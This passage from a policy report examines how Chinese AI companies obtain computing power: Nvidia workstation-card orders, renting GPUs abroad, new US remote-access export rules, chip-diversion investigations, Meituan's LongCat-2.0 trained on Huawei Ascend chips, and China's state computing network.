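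In the right-hand column, ByteDance's figure is the number of GPUs used for one job, and Baidu's is the number of chips it says it has switched on. The Alibaba and Tencent figures are how many GPUs a network was designed to support, and a company can design a network for 100,000 GPUs without owning that many. All four figures are at least a year old, so any of these companies may have built something bigger since.

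### Three million workstation cards

In October 2026 Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX PRO 5500 cards from Nvidia at about $11,400 each. The report, which The Indian Express published as *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*, cites two people familiar with the matter. None of the companies has confirmed it. The card is made for powerful desktop computers and is among the best Nvidia products that Chinese companies can still buy.

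Orders of this size are a better guide to demand than to future fleets. Customers in China had ordered more than 6 million cards in total, but one source said Nvidia could make at most 3 million in 2027 for the whole world. Another source said Nvidia had told its partners to expect 5% to 10% of what they asked for. For the three platform companies, that would be 150,000 to 300,000 cards, worth $1.7 billion to $3.4 billion. Buyers who expect to receive only part of an order also have a reason to ask for more than they need.

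The card has 84 GB of memory and as many processor cores as the RTX 5090, Nvidia's top gaming card, according to Tom's Hardware's *China’s tech giants drop $35 billion on export-compliant Nvidia RTX Pro 5500*. Its computing speed is less certain. Nvidia has kept the gaming cards it adapts for China just below 4,800 TPP, a threshold in the American export rules equal to 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second. If the new card follows that pattern, it has at most 0.3 times the speed of an H100, and the 150,000 to 300,000 cards would add at most 45,000 to 90,000 H100-equivalents.

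The card costs $11,400 and counts as 0.3 of an H100, which works out to about $38,000 per H100-equivalent, compared with about $27,000 for an H200. Its memory is cheaper, at $136 per gigabyte against $191, which fits the companies' reported plan to use the cards mainly for inference. Sixty-seven of the cards could hold one copy of Moonshot's Kimi K3, but they would produce answers more slowly than data-centre chips because their graphics memory is slower.

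Training is harder because the links between cards are slow. Nvidia's current workstation cards have no NVLink, so they pass data through the PCIe slot at up to about 64 GB/s in each direction, a third of the H800's speed within a server. DeepSeek calculated for V4-Pro that each gigabyte per second supports about 6.1 trillion operations a second, so 64 GB/s supports about 390 trillion, while the card's 8-bit peak would be up to 600 trillion. The slot also has to carry traffic to the rest of the cluster, and using tens of thousands of cards would multiply the number of connections that can fail.

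On arithmetic alone, 12,000 such cards running at 35% of their peak could pre-train a model like V4-Pro in 90 days, but nobody has published a run of that size on workstation cards. The cards are better suited to experimenting on small models, adapting a finished model to a narrow task, and generating rollouts for reinforcement learning, which is a form of inference. Using them for this work would free a company's H800s and H200s for pre-training.

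### How renting abroad works

A company based outside China buys Nvidia servers, installs them in a data centre in a country such as Malaysia or Indonesia, and sells computing time. Engineers in China log in over the internet, run their training jobs and copy the finished model home, while the chips stay abroad.

This business changed the trade in chips. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were regularly among the top ten importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review. Everlyn and colleagues expect the data-centre capacity that Chinese platform companies lease overseas to double from about 2 gigawatts in 2026 to nearly 4 in 2029. They say this excludes hundreds of thousands of GPUs rented from Western cloud companies. Their estimate dates from September 2026, before the new rule, and the leased capacity also includes ordinary servers, some of them for TikTok.

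There is little public evidence on which models were trained in these data centres. *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli*, a Polish news article from Telepolis, recounts press reports from autumn 2025 that Alibaba had trained Qwen models and ByteDance had trained Doubao models on Nvidia chips in rented Southeast Asian data centres. The article doesn't specify which versions, how many chips they took or whether all the training happened there. Doubao is the name of both ByteDance's main model family and its chatbot, which has 345 million monthly users according to Everlyn and colleagues. Because ByteDance keeps Doubao's weights private, Unemployment Labs' method can't identify the type of chip used to train it.

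A smaller but better-described case is INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up. The Wall Street Journal found that it had access to about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to Telepolis. They came as 32 GB200 systems of 72 GPUs each, in a deal worth up to $100 million, and the Indonesian operator bought them only after finding its Chinese customer. The chips are equivalent to about 5,800 H100s, and at 35% of peak they could pre-train a model like V4-Pro in eight weeks. If a little-known start-up could rent a cluster of that size, Alibaba or ByteDance could have rented one big enough for a leading model.

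The White House has alleged that Moonshot used chips in Thailand, which would be the same kind of arrangement. No Chinese lab has named a foreign data centre in a technical paper as the place where it trained a model.

### What the law now allows

Until November 2026, American rules gave regulators little power over chips that Chinese companies rented abroad. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate remote use of controlled items as well as their shipment. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips* reports that the Senate had not passed it by 17 November. The bill will lapse unless the Senate passes it before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

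BIS issued its own rule without waiting for the bill, which weakens the rule's legal footing. WilmerHale points out that BIS had campaigned for the bill, apparently because it thought it needed new powers, and now claims to have them already. A cloud company that is refused a licence could use this in a legal challenge. Unless a court overturns the rule, suppliers have to treat it as binding.

Under the rule, data centres that share workloads count as one, so an operator can't stay below the threshold of 750 H100-equivalents by spreading a customer over several linked sites. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule also covers chips already installed abroad if their use changes. Access through an intermediary is covered too, and American-run data centres get no exemption from the limit on Chinese customers.

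Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a second restriction, on hardware. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the end customer is, unless the recipient is an American company and the supplier reports the shipments to BIS. Sales to a local operator like the one that served INF Tech would need a licence even if the operator had no Chinese customers.

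The rule has one exemption that suits ByteDance and Alibaba. It applies to data centres that provide computing to Chinese companies only for "commercial recommender systems", the software that ranks videos or products for each user. TikTok's feed and Alibaba's shopping sites depend on such systems. The software must only rank or filter existing content, so the exemption doesn't cover training a Qwen or Doubao model. It would be hard for outsiders to check what the GPUs are used for, since the same ones can do both jobs.

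Nvidia had begun to set its own limits. In early November the Financial Times, citing five people, reported that Nvidia had told data-centre partners to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese customers (Yeni Şafak, *Nvidia orders partners to cut China exposure*). The demand applied only to future contracts. Nvidia made it verbally, to partners worldwide, according to Udinmwen (2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied it to AFP. ABP Live cites a separate CNBC report that Nvidia would not sell to customers renting more than half of their GPUs to Chinese companies.

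The choice of 51% probably has a legal reason. BIS says the 2023 rule already applied where a Chinese company was the "exclusive or primary" remote user of a data centre, meaning it used more than half of the computing. A cloud company that keeps Chinese customers below half would not meet that test. The new threshold of 750 H100-equivalents is much stricter for large sites. A Chinese customer that rented the remaining 49% of a data centre with more than about 1,530 H100-equivalents would exceed it, and the operator would need a licence.

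No public record yet shows how many licences BIS will grant or how many operators will apply before the February 2027 deadline. Malaysia may provide some data, since its trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA.

### Megaspeed and Supermicro

Two American criminal investigations provide the best figures for the flow of chips through individual companies in Southeast Asia. The larger one concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rented Nvidia chips to Alibaba and other Chinese firms. It imported at least 136,000 chips worth $4.6 billion between 2023 and November 2025, according to Bloomberg reporting that Grunewald cites. That is about $34,000 per chip, a normal price for a Hopper chip with its server. Megaspeed's imports were 66 times the number of GPUs DeepSeek reported for V3. Citing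 Bloomberg and the New York Times, C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that investigates illicit trade, calls Megaspeed the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia.

Besides being a customer, Alibaba reportedly lent Megaspeed money and took the company's Malaysian business as collateral, Grunewald writes, citing the Financial Times. If Alibaba had effectively owned the chips, supplying them would have required a licence under the 2023 rule. The reports don't establish whether it did, or how many of the 136,000 chips it used.

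American officials suspect that some of Megaspeed's chips went to China. When Nvidia checked in late 2025, it found about 86,000 chips and could not find the other 50,000. It later said visits to more warehouses had identified "substantially" all of them, though it gave no number. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, said the company had "counted every one". Nvidia told officials it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they didn't have Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

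The Commerce and Justice Departments confirmed on 16 November that they were investigating Megaspeed. Khaleej Times' *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports following Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that Commerce opened its inquiry in 2024 and that Nvidia put the company on a "no sell" list in June 2025. The New York Times found that a Malaysian subsidiary kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months after that, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. Nvidia argues that the Commerce Department had given permission.

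The other investigation concerns servers made by Super Micro, an American manufacturer. In March 2026 prosecutors charged one of its co-founders with smuggling AI servers to China. A Bangkok firm, OBON, reportedly received at least about $2.5 billion worth of the servers. At Megaspeed's average price, that is about 74,000 chips, which would draw about 100 megawatts. Grunewald independently estimates over 100 megawatts and notes that all of Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts of data-centre capacity. It is therefore doubtful that all the servers stayed there, but the charge doesn't prove smuggling, and the servers' value doesn't show how many reached China or who used them.

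Documents available to outsiders cover very little of this trade. C4ADS searched government trade records and found 50 diverted shipments between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million, or 0.3% of Megaspeed's imports. It considers this total almost certainly too low, partly because it counted only shipments whose paperwork named the chips.

Epoch AI, a research institute, instead added up allegations of diverted or missing chips. By the end of 2025 these came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, a quarter of what it estimates China had legally imported or made itself, which implies a supply of about 1.2 million from those two sources. If the allegations include Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips, Nvidia's later explanation could reduce the total by up to a sixth.

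Subtracting both of Epoch's figures from ChinaTalk's 2.8 million leaves about 1.3 million H100-equivalents for chips rented abroad and anything added in 2026. That remainder is very uncertain, because the two estimates use different methods and dates, and ChinaTalk is confident of its total only to within a factor of ten. ChinaTalk also lists remote access as one of its two largest unknowns. Grunewald similarly concludes that smuggled and remotely accessed chips probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. If he is right, the November rule puts a large part of the platform companies' best hardware at risk, although it cannot in practice reach chips smuggled into China.

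## Have frontier models been trained on Chinese-made chips?

One probably has. On 30 June 2026 Meituan announced LongCat-2.0, a model as large as DeepSeek's V4-Pro, and said it had trained the model from start to finish on Chinese accelerators. Meituan has not named the maker of the chips or the owner of the cluster, and no outsider has verified its account. In the other known cases, the model was much smaller or less capable, or the developers started from weights that another lab had trained.

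Whether Chinese-made chips can train frontier models affects who can control that training. State-backed data centres can fill up with Huawei's chips without an American licence. If those chips can train a leading model, the government could steer such training runs into centres that it owns or whose computing time it allocates. Otherwise, the runs will stay with whoever has obtained Nvidia chips.

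Headlines often merge four claims: that Chinese chips can run a finished model, that they can post-train one, that they can pre-train a small one, and that they can pre-train a frontier-size one. Running a finished model is the easiest, and pre-training a frontier-size model is by far the hardest.

### Running a finished model

Chinese chips can serve AI models to users. Zhipu reports using more than 100,000 of them to do so, and DeepSeek has ordered Huawei's Ascend chips for the same purpose. CNA's *China's Meituan says new AI model trained on domestic chips* reports that both labs' flagship models can run on chips from Huawei and other Chinese makers.

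When Meituan released LongCat-2.0's weights on 6 July, Huawei, Moore Threads and MetaX immediately confirmed that their chips supported it, according to Caixin's *Meituan Open-Sources 1.6-Trillion-Parameter AI Model Built on Chinese Chips* (2026). This means the model runs on their chips, not that Meituan trained it on them, although Meituan has invested in both Moore Threads and MetaX.

### Post-training DeepSeek-V4 on Ascend

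*SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a report by the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, describes in detail how to train a model of frontier size on Ascend chips. The institute's engineers further trained DeepSeek's published V4 weights on operations research, the mathematics of planning things like delivery routes and factory schedules. They used Huawei's CloudMatrix384, a "supernode" that closely links 384 Ascend 910C chips. James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, describes what is probably the same project and cites the Shenzhen government for a cluster of 1,000 of these chips.

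Training began with more text on the subject, followed by about 10,000 worked examples. The average score on four operations-research tests rose from 60.5% to 71.8% for V4-Flash and from 70.2% to 77.3% for V4-Pro. The engineers adjusted all 1.6 trillion of V4-Pro's parameters, so the chips had to hold and update the entire model, as they would in pre-training.

With the open-source software the engineers started from, the chips ran the model's arithmetic at only 11.67% of their peak speed. DeepSeek reached about 34% with V3 on H800s after months of work. The Shenzhen engineers raised their figure to 34.22% by changing how they split the model between chips, moving some work to ordinary processors and rewriting the slowest programs. At that rate, 1,000 chips would need more than 13 months to pre-train V4-Pro from scratch.

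The project did not test the hardest parts of frontier training. It started from DeepSeek's weights, which were probably trained on Blackwell chips, and it did not use reinforcement learning, which makes up much of the post-training at DeepSeek and Moonshot. Even if each worked example were 10,000 tokens long, the full set would contain about 100 million tokens, compared with the 33 trillion in V4-Pro's pre-training. A cluster of 1,000 chips also breaks down far less often than one of 50,000.

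### Pre-training smaller models

The best-known small model trained on Chinese chips is Zhipu's GLM-Image, an image generator. In January 2026 Zhipu said it had trained the model entirely on Huawei's Ascend servers, using MindSpore, Huawei's alternative to the PyTorch software most labs use. GLM-Image has two parts, with 9 billion and 7 billion parameters. The claim is plausible, but training a model of that size takes only a small fraction of the computing power needed for a leading language model.

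Some accounts made the same claim for GLM-5, Zhipu's language model of February 2026, which has 744 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active. But Zhipu had presented Chinese chips as a way to run GLM-5. The Shenzhen engineers cite GLM-5 among work whose post-training depended on software for Nvidia's or Google's chips, and they would have had good reason to mention any Ascend precedent. There is no good evidence that Zhipu pre-trained any of its flagship models on Ascend.

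Other makers' chips have trained small models too. *JuZhou 1.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes an image generator trained on 224 K100 accelerators from Hygon, a Chinese chip designer. Engineers from the server maker Sugon helped the developers fix individual operations and check the training calculations. Moore Threads says its chip clusters have achieved several "domestic chip training domestic models" breakthroughs, but the Global Times article reporting this, *China's 'Nvidia alternative' Moore Threads posts 147.42% growth in H1 revenue* (2026), gives no model sizes.

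Two companies went further on Ascend before Meituan did. iFlytek, a speech-recognition company on the US Entity List since 2019, opened a cluster of Ascend chips with Huawei in 2023 and says it trains its Spark models on Chinese hardware. In September 2024 the state-owned operator China Telecom announced that it had trained a trillion-parameter model on a cluster of about 10,000 Chinese chips. It also published the weights of a smaller one, TeleChat2-115B, and put its training text at about 10 trillion tokens. All 115 billion parameters are active for every token, so the usual formula gives:

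6 × 115 billion × 10 trillion ≈ 6.9 × 10^24 FLOP

Training TeleChat2 took twice as much computation as training DeepSeek-V3, which came out three months later and was far more capable. If China Telecom's figures are right, Chinese chips could already do as much computation in 2024 as training V3 required. TeleChat2 doesn't count as a frontier model because it was not among China's strongest, but its weakness may have been due more to its design and data than to the chips.

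### What Meituan says about LongCat-2.0

Meituan's *LongCat-2.0*, the description published with the weights, gives the model 1.6 trillion parameters, about 48 billion of them active for each token, and more than 35 trillion tokens of training text. Meituan writes that pre-training took "millions of accelerator-days" and that it never had to go back to an earlier version. The formula gives:

6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP

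This is slightly more than for V4-Pro and three times as much as for V3. The Standard's *China's Meituan says new AI model trained on domestic chips* quotes Meituan as saying it trained the model "from scratch" on 50,000 domestic chips. Meituan calls LongCat-2.0 the first model with more than a trillion parameters to be trained and run on a Chinese cluster of this kind. China Telecom's announcement makes that claim debatable. Trivium China's *Meituan trains trillion-parameter model on domestic chips* (2026) more cautiously calls it the largest model so far to complete training on Chinese-made chips.

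Meituan has not named the chipmaker, although Udinmwen (2026) wrote in *LongCat-2.0 outperformed Gemini 3.1 Pro on several coding benchmarks* that Huawei chips had "just proved they can train frontier-scale AI models". The evidence points to Huawei. According to *Meituan debuts China's biggest AI model trained on local chips* (Shen, 2026), Meituan wrote on WeChat that it had used HCCL, Huawei's counterpart to Nvidia's NCCL communication library. *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs* (xyzlabs) reports that developers inferred the chip was Huawei's Ascend 910C from details such as 64 GB of memory per die (the piece of silicon that does the computing). A 910C has two dies and 128 GB in total.

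The cluster's layout also suggests which chips Meituan used. Tabbit, a browser company, summarizes Meituan's technical post in *LongCat-2.0 Official Technical Blog* (2026). The summary, which Tabbit marks as unverified, describes supernodes of up to 48 machines. At eight chips per machine, that makes up to 384 chips, the size of a CloudMatrix384. Meituan therefore very likely used 910Cs. It can't have used the newer 950DT, which was not yet on sale.

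Nobody has identified the cluster's owner or location. At about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, 50,000 chips would draw 75 megawatts, 25 times as much as Fire-Flyer 2. Meituan could have bought the chips or rented them from Huawei's cloud division, another company or a state-backed data centre. At the 100,000 yuan that High-Flyer paid for each A100, 50,000 chips would cost 5 billion yuan (about $700 million), which should be visible in the capital spending of a listed company like Meituan, while rent would be harder to spot among its other expenses.

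### Do Meituan's figures fit together?

The figures are consistent with each other, but they imply that the chips did much less work than they could have. According to xyzlabs, Meituan reported that training used over 30% of the chips' peak speed. At 30%, 50,000 910Cs would finish the run in about 10 days. Tabbit's summary gives a training time of more than a month, and "millions" of accelerator-days means at least two million, or 40 days on 50,000 chips. Over two million accelerator-days, 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP averages about 58 trillion operations a second per chip, or 7% of a 910C's peak.

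Some of the gap may come from counting dies as chips, because Huawei's software treats the two dies of a 910C as separate devices. If Meituan did this, it used about 25,000 chips, and the average rises to 15%. Meituan also trained on hundreds of billions of tokens in texts of a million tokens, and the formula leaves out most of the attention work this required. To save memory, the chips discarded some intermediate results and recalculated them, which the formula doesn't count either. Faults and idle time could account for the rest.

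At V3's efficiency, the same run would take about 340,000 H800-days, so Meituan used at least nearly six times as many chip-days. The electricity would still have been cheap, since two million chip-days at 1.5 kilowatts use 72 million kilowatt-hours, which would cost about 36 million yuan ($5 million) at half a yuan per kilowatt-hour. A company that can get enough Ascends can train on them despite the inefficiency, but it can't use the extra chips to answer users at the same time.

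### How good is the model?

Meituan compared LongCat-2.0 with leading American models. It ran some of the tests itself and copied other scores from the developers' own reports.

| Test | LongCat-2.0 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (repairing real software) | 59.5 | 58.6 | 54.2 | 69.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 70.8 | 73.8 | 70.7 | 78.9 |
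| BrowseComp (finding facts online) | 79.9 | 84.4 | 85.9 | 84.3 |
| GPQA-diamond (graduate-level science) | 88.9 | 93.6 | 94.3 | 92.4 |
| IMO-AnswerBench (olympiad mathematics) | 81.8 | 79.5 | 90.0 | 75.3 |

LongCat-2.0 is competitive in coding, which Meituan designed it for, but weaker in science and web research. These scores are of little use for judging Nvidia's advantage, because Google trains Gemini on its own TPU chips and Anthropic uses chips from several makers. Rival Chinese models that were probably trained on Nvidia chips are a better comparison. Developers quoted by xyzlabs placed LongCat-2.0 slightly above Zhipu's GLM-5.1 in coding but below GLM-5.2.

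Meituan also cites the model's popularity on OpenRouter, a developer marketplace for AI models, where a preview was among the three most used. xyzlabs treats this as an endorsement by paying customers, but Tabbit describes the preview as free, so the ranking is weak evidence of quality.

### What makes training on Ascend hard?

The difficulties lie in the links between chips, the memory, the failures and the software, not in the chips' peak speed.

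Before the engineers in the Shenzhen project improved the system, the chips spent 52% of their working time on communication. Sending tokens to their experts, which had caused DeepSeek the most trouble on H800s, took only 8%, because the links inside a supernode are fast. Adding up partial results from chips that share the same layers or hold copies of them took 25%, and passing results from one group of layers to the next took 19%. The links between supernodes are slower, and 50,000 chips would need about 130 supernodes. According to Tabbit's summary, the supernodes made Meituan's training about 30% faster.

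AI accelerators need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips mounted next to the processor. The United States has restricted exports of this memory to China since December 2024, which limits how many accelerators Huawei can finish, however many processors it has. When each accelerator has little memory, engineers also have to split the model across more of them during training, which increases the communication between them.

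**Failures.** If each chip or its connections fail once every five years on average, a cluster of 50,000 chips has about 27 failures a day. If every failure stops the whole run for 20 minutes, the cluster loses nine hours a day. Meituan says it cut its daily failure rate by more than 70%, which would reduce the loss in this example to less than three hours. Some faults don't stop the run but corrupt its results. For example, a flipped bit can change a number and spoil later calculations. Meituan's engineers looked for such errors and made operations repeatable, so the same inputs always give the same result and any difference reveals a faulty chip.

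Most AI software is written for Nvidia's CUDA and has to be rewritten for Ascend. Ordinary matrix multiplication already works well, and in the Shenzhen project it kept the chips' matrix units busy over 90% of the time. The main problem was V4's sparse attention, in which each token uses information only from selected earlier tokens. It took up about a quarter of computing time. The programs had to gather data scattered across memory, which left the arithmetic units active less than 10% of the time.

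Meituan had the same problem and changed its model, LongCat-2.0, to select more of its tokens in continuous blocks, which the hardware can read in one go. DeepSeek had similarly designed V3 around the H800's slow chip-to-chip links. A lab can compensate for much of a chip's weakness this way, but it takes time and engineers who know both the model and the chip. Meituan says its team began working with domestic chips in 2023.

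### How many chips can Huawei make?

Estimates for 2026 come from unnamed sources and count different products. In September 2025 Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, roughly twice as many as in 2025. Outlook Business reports a limit that, read generously, would let Huawei also make 300,000 of the newer 950DTs. If Huawei made both amounts, its output for the year would be about 630,000 H100-equivalents. Both chip counts are optimistic, because Huawei could miss its plan and the memory shortage affects both chips.

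Huawei makes enough chips for a few large training runs. Meituan's 50,000 chips equal a twelfth of the planned 910C output. Inference creates more demand than training, and DeepSeek alone wants 160,000 950DTs for it. A lab that trains on Ascend therefore has to compete with inference customers, who can use the same chips with much less trouble.

### How much does Meituan's run prove?

Meituan's account is credible because its details agree with one another and with the hardware Huawei sells. But the company has reasons to exaggerate, since it has invested in two Chinese chipmakers and the government encourages companies to use domestic chips. When LongCat-2.0 was announced, The Decoder's *Meituan's LongCat-2.0 shows China can train massive AI models without Nvidia* noted that Meituan's claim was hard to verify because outsiders could not yet download the model. They can now search its weights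 for the traces that Nvidia chips leave in a model's starting values. Finding these traces would contradict Meituan's account, while their absence would fit the account but not prove it.

If the account is true, it is now possible to train a model the size of V4-Pro on Chinese chips, but that doesn't make them the best choice for a lab that can get other chips. DeepSeek gave up on training R1's successor on Ascend in 2025 and doesn't currently plan to train on the 950DT. CNA reports that most Chinese models are still commonly believed to be trained on Nvidia chips, and no other lab has claimed a training run on Meituan's scale.

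A state-backed centre that wanted to host such a run would have to connect all the chips on one network and keep them working together for weeks. Meituan says its engineers have managed that, after three years of work on domestic chips. Even poor software would in theory be fast enough, since 50,000 910Cs running the open-source software the Shenzhen engineers started from could do the arithmetic for V4-Pro's pre-training in about 24 days.

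## Do these clusters sit outside the state-coordinated computing network?

These clusters sit outside the state-coordinated network only in some senses. DeepSeek is planning a data centre in Ulanqab, a hub of the network, and state media present the project as part of the national programme. But none of the eight companies has reported training a leading model on computing time that a state platform assigned. Even the locations of most of the other clusters are unknown.

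A cluster can be outside the network in four ways:

- It stands in a place that is not a hub.
- It belongs to a private company and uses no state money.
- Its owner or tenant decides what runs on it, and no state platform schedules the work.
- The state has no record of it.

A private company can build a data center in one of the network's hubs, register it with the authorities and still decide for itself which models to train there.

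### Hubs and data-centre zones

The network began as a plan for where to put data centres. Its best-known part, the "East Data, West Computing" programme, steers data processing from China's crowded eastern cities to western regions with cheap land and electricity. In February 2022, China's State Council announced that the government had approved eight hubs and planned ten "data-centre clusters". It compared the programme to the projects that carry water, gas and electricity across the country. This section calls the ten "clusters" zones because they are areas of land for data centres.

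Four hubs are prosperous regions: Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei, the Yangtze River Delta, the Greater Bay Area around Hong Kong and Guangzhou, and Chengdu-Chongqing. The other four are Inner Mongolia, Ningxia, Gansu and Guizhou, which the central planning agency had already announced in December 2021, according to Data Center Dynamics' *China plans four more data center mega clusters*. Inner Mongolia's approval therefore came slightly before the programme's official launch.

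The government originally wanted the western hubs mainly for work that can wait, such as storage and backup, according to China Briefing's *Eastern Data, Western Computing*. Training a model can also wait, since a few milliseconds of extra delay don't affect users. Wang Zhaoyang, who runs Alibaba's data centres, gives this as one reason AI training has moved west, according to The Standard's *Surging AI computing demand reshapes China's data center landscape*.

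In the 2021 plan for the hubs, officials set out to coordinate policy on land, energy, water and electricity, and to stop regions from all building at once without enough customers. Control was also an aim. *« Données à l'Est, calcul à l'Ouest »* (Opalinski, 2026) quotes President Xi Jinping's call in November 2021 for digital infrastructure that is "secure and controllable". These aims don't require the state to own the data centres.

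Being in one of the network's hubs is weak evidence that a cluster belongs to the network, because hubs are large. High-Flyer's home city of Hangzhou is in the Yangtze River Delta hub, and Shenzhen is in the Greater Bay Area hub, but a company could rent a server room in either city without dealing with the programme. Being in one of the network's zones is stronger evidence. Sinocities' *Mapping China's inland data centers* lists Zhangjiakou near Beijing, Shaoguan north of Guangzhou, Zhongwei in Ningxia and Qingyang in Gansu among the zones. Moonshot reportedly rented 32 Blackwell servers in Qingyang, so even chips that America bars from China can end up in one of the network's locations.

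### How the scheduling platforms work

Since 2023 the government has worked harder to connect data centres so that customers can find and buy spare capacity anywhere in the country. It aims to connect the "public" resources of the leading providers by 2026 and to achieve basic nationwide coverage by 2028, according to its action plan for linking computing resources. "Public" apparently means capacity offered to outside customers. That would include much of what Alibaba Cloud sells, but not a cluster that a lab keeps for itself.

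The construction plan for the platforms describes one national node, several regional ones and several for particular industries. They work in roughly this way:

1. A provider connects its systems to a node through a standard interface.
2. The node gives each resource an identifier, much like a web address.
3. Customers search for capacity, compare offers, pay, and submit their jobs through the node's service centre.
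4. A gateway that reads the identifiers collects live information from providers, platforms and applications, which the node uses to monitor security.

By August 2025, ten of mainland China's 31 provincial-level regions, including Shanghai, Zhejiang, Jiangsu, Henan and Qinghai, had connected their own platforms to the national one (Zhu, 2025, *First 10 Provinces Connect to China's National Computing Power Platform*).

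These platforms suit small jobs and inference better than pre-training. A platform can find free chips in five cities, but it can't combine them into one cluster. A lab could book one large cluster for two months through a platform, but for an order that large it would have little reason to do so instead of negotiating directly with the owner.

Joining the network seems to be voluntary, at least in Inner Mongolia. In a June 2024 policy, the regional government offered companies that connect to its local scheduling platform a bonus of 10% of their sales there, up to 2 million yuan a year. Customers who spend at least 1 million yuan a year on the platform can get 30% back, with the same cap, which they reach after spending about 6.7 million yuan ($1 million). Zhipu's accounts suggest it spent about 1.65 billion yuan on research computing in the first half of 2026, so the full annual rebate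 would cover about five hours of that spending. The scheme is designed for universities and small companies.

### What the official figures measure

Chinese officials usually count computing capacity in "P", short for petaflops. One P is 10^15 operations a second, the speed of one H100 on 16-bit numbers. In 2023 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* set a national target of more than 300,000P by 2025, with 35% of it (about 105,000P) for AI.

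Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, now claims more computing power than the old national target. Lian (2026), writing in a newspaper published by the National Bureau of Statistics, puts the city's total above 125,000P, of which 96%, or 120,000P, is for AI. If the AI figure counts 16-bit operations, it equals 120,000 H100s, about 4% of ChinaTalk's estimate for all the chips that Chinese companies hold or rent. But official totals often omit the number format, and the same chips score much lower on 32-bit numbers. Growth since 2023 probably explains most of Hohhot's lead over the target, and differences in counting may explain some of it.

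Figures on use are scarcer. Epoch AI, which estimates the size of data centres from public records and satellite images, cites a reported occupancy rate of about 76% for the racks in Horinger New Area, the data-centre district near Hohhot. This is the share of racks that customers have filled, and it doesn't measure how heavily the chips in them are used or for what.

Ulanqab's figures are mostly for signed contracts. The city had signed 84 data-centre projects worth more than 500 billion yuan (about $75 billion) by the end of 2025, according to Toyo Keizai's *｢AIデータセンター｣が中国･内モンゴルの草原地帯に集積する背景*. It had signed more than 100 by the time Xi visited on 16 October 2026. HK01's *草原何以成算力高地* (2026) reports that the industry earned 5.68 billion yuan there in the first eight months of the year. Annualised, that is less than 2% of the investment signed by the end of 2025, which suggests that companies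 have not yet built most of the capacity they promised.

A 2024 index from Tsinghua University scores the hubs on equipment efficiency, energy savings and use of clean power. These measures are useful for judging energy policy, but a hub could score well whether it trained a frontier model or stored videos.

### Applying the four tests

The table applies the four tests to the main clusters in this report. "Unknown" means no public document or named source settles the question.

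| Cluster | In a hub? | State-owned or state-financed? | Scheduled by a state platform? | Reported to the state? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire-Flyer 2 | Unknown | No sign of it; High-Flyer paid | No; High-Flyer's own software did this | Unknown |
| DeepSeek's planned site in Ulanqab | Yes; position within the city not public | Unknown; DeepSeek is to build it | Unknown; not yet running | Almost certainly, for land and power |
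| Alibaba's cluster used by Moonshot | Unknown | Apparently not; Alibaba is the reported supplier | Unknown | Unknown |
| Z.ai's planned data centre | Unknown | Unknown; three cities have invested in the company | Unknown | Unknown |
| Meituan's cluster | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Rented sites abroad | No | No sign of it; foreign operators own the machines | No; the platforms link capacity in China | Unknown |
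| Shenzhen Ascend cluster | Yes, in the Greater Bay Area | Unknown | Unknown | Yes; the city government has described it |

Of the 28 answers, 18 are unknown. Only the rented sites abroad are clearly outside the network on two tests, and no cluster is clearly outside it on all four.

Little is public about Z.ai's planned site, so it is hard to tell whether it would sit outside the state network. ServerNews' *DeepSeek построит собственный гигаваттный ИИ ЦОД во Внутренней Монголии* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the company wants a one-gigawatt data centre with only Chinese chips. For Meituan, the most important unknown is who owns the 50,000 chips. If a state-backed data centre owns them, the largest known training run on Chinese chips took place on the state's machines.

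The ownership test can also give different answers for the building, the chips and the work. According to Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026), the data-centre company VNET runs a campus in Ulanqab that holds about 123,000 H100-equivalents and draws 221 megawatts. That would make the campus about as large as all the capacity Hohhot reports. Epoch AI thinks the chips are Huawei's 910Cs and that they "possibly" belong to ByteDance. VNET is a commercial company listed in New York, but a state-owned group from Shandong province bought about 42% of it in 2023. The state may therefore own part of the building while a private company owns all the chips, and only that company may know which model it is training on them.

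### Is DeepSeek's site inside the hub?

A cluster in Ulanqab is inside the Inner Mongolia hub but may not be inside the hub's zone. The regional government defines the zone as two separate areas, Horinger New Area and the Jining big-data park, which is in Ulanqab. Policies from 2022 and 2024 both use this definition. Ulanqab therefore belongs to the network in the strict sense, because it contains part of the zone.

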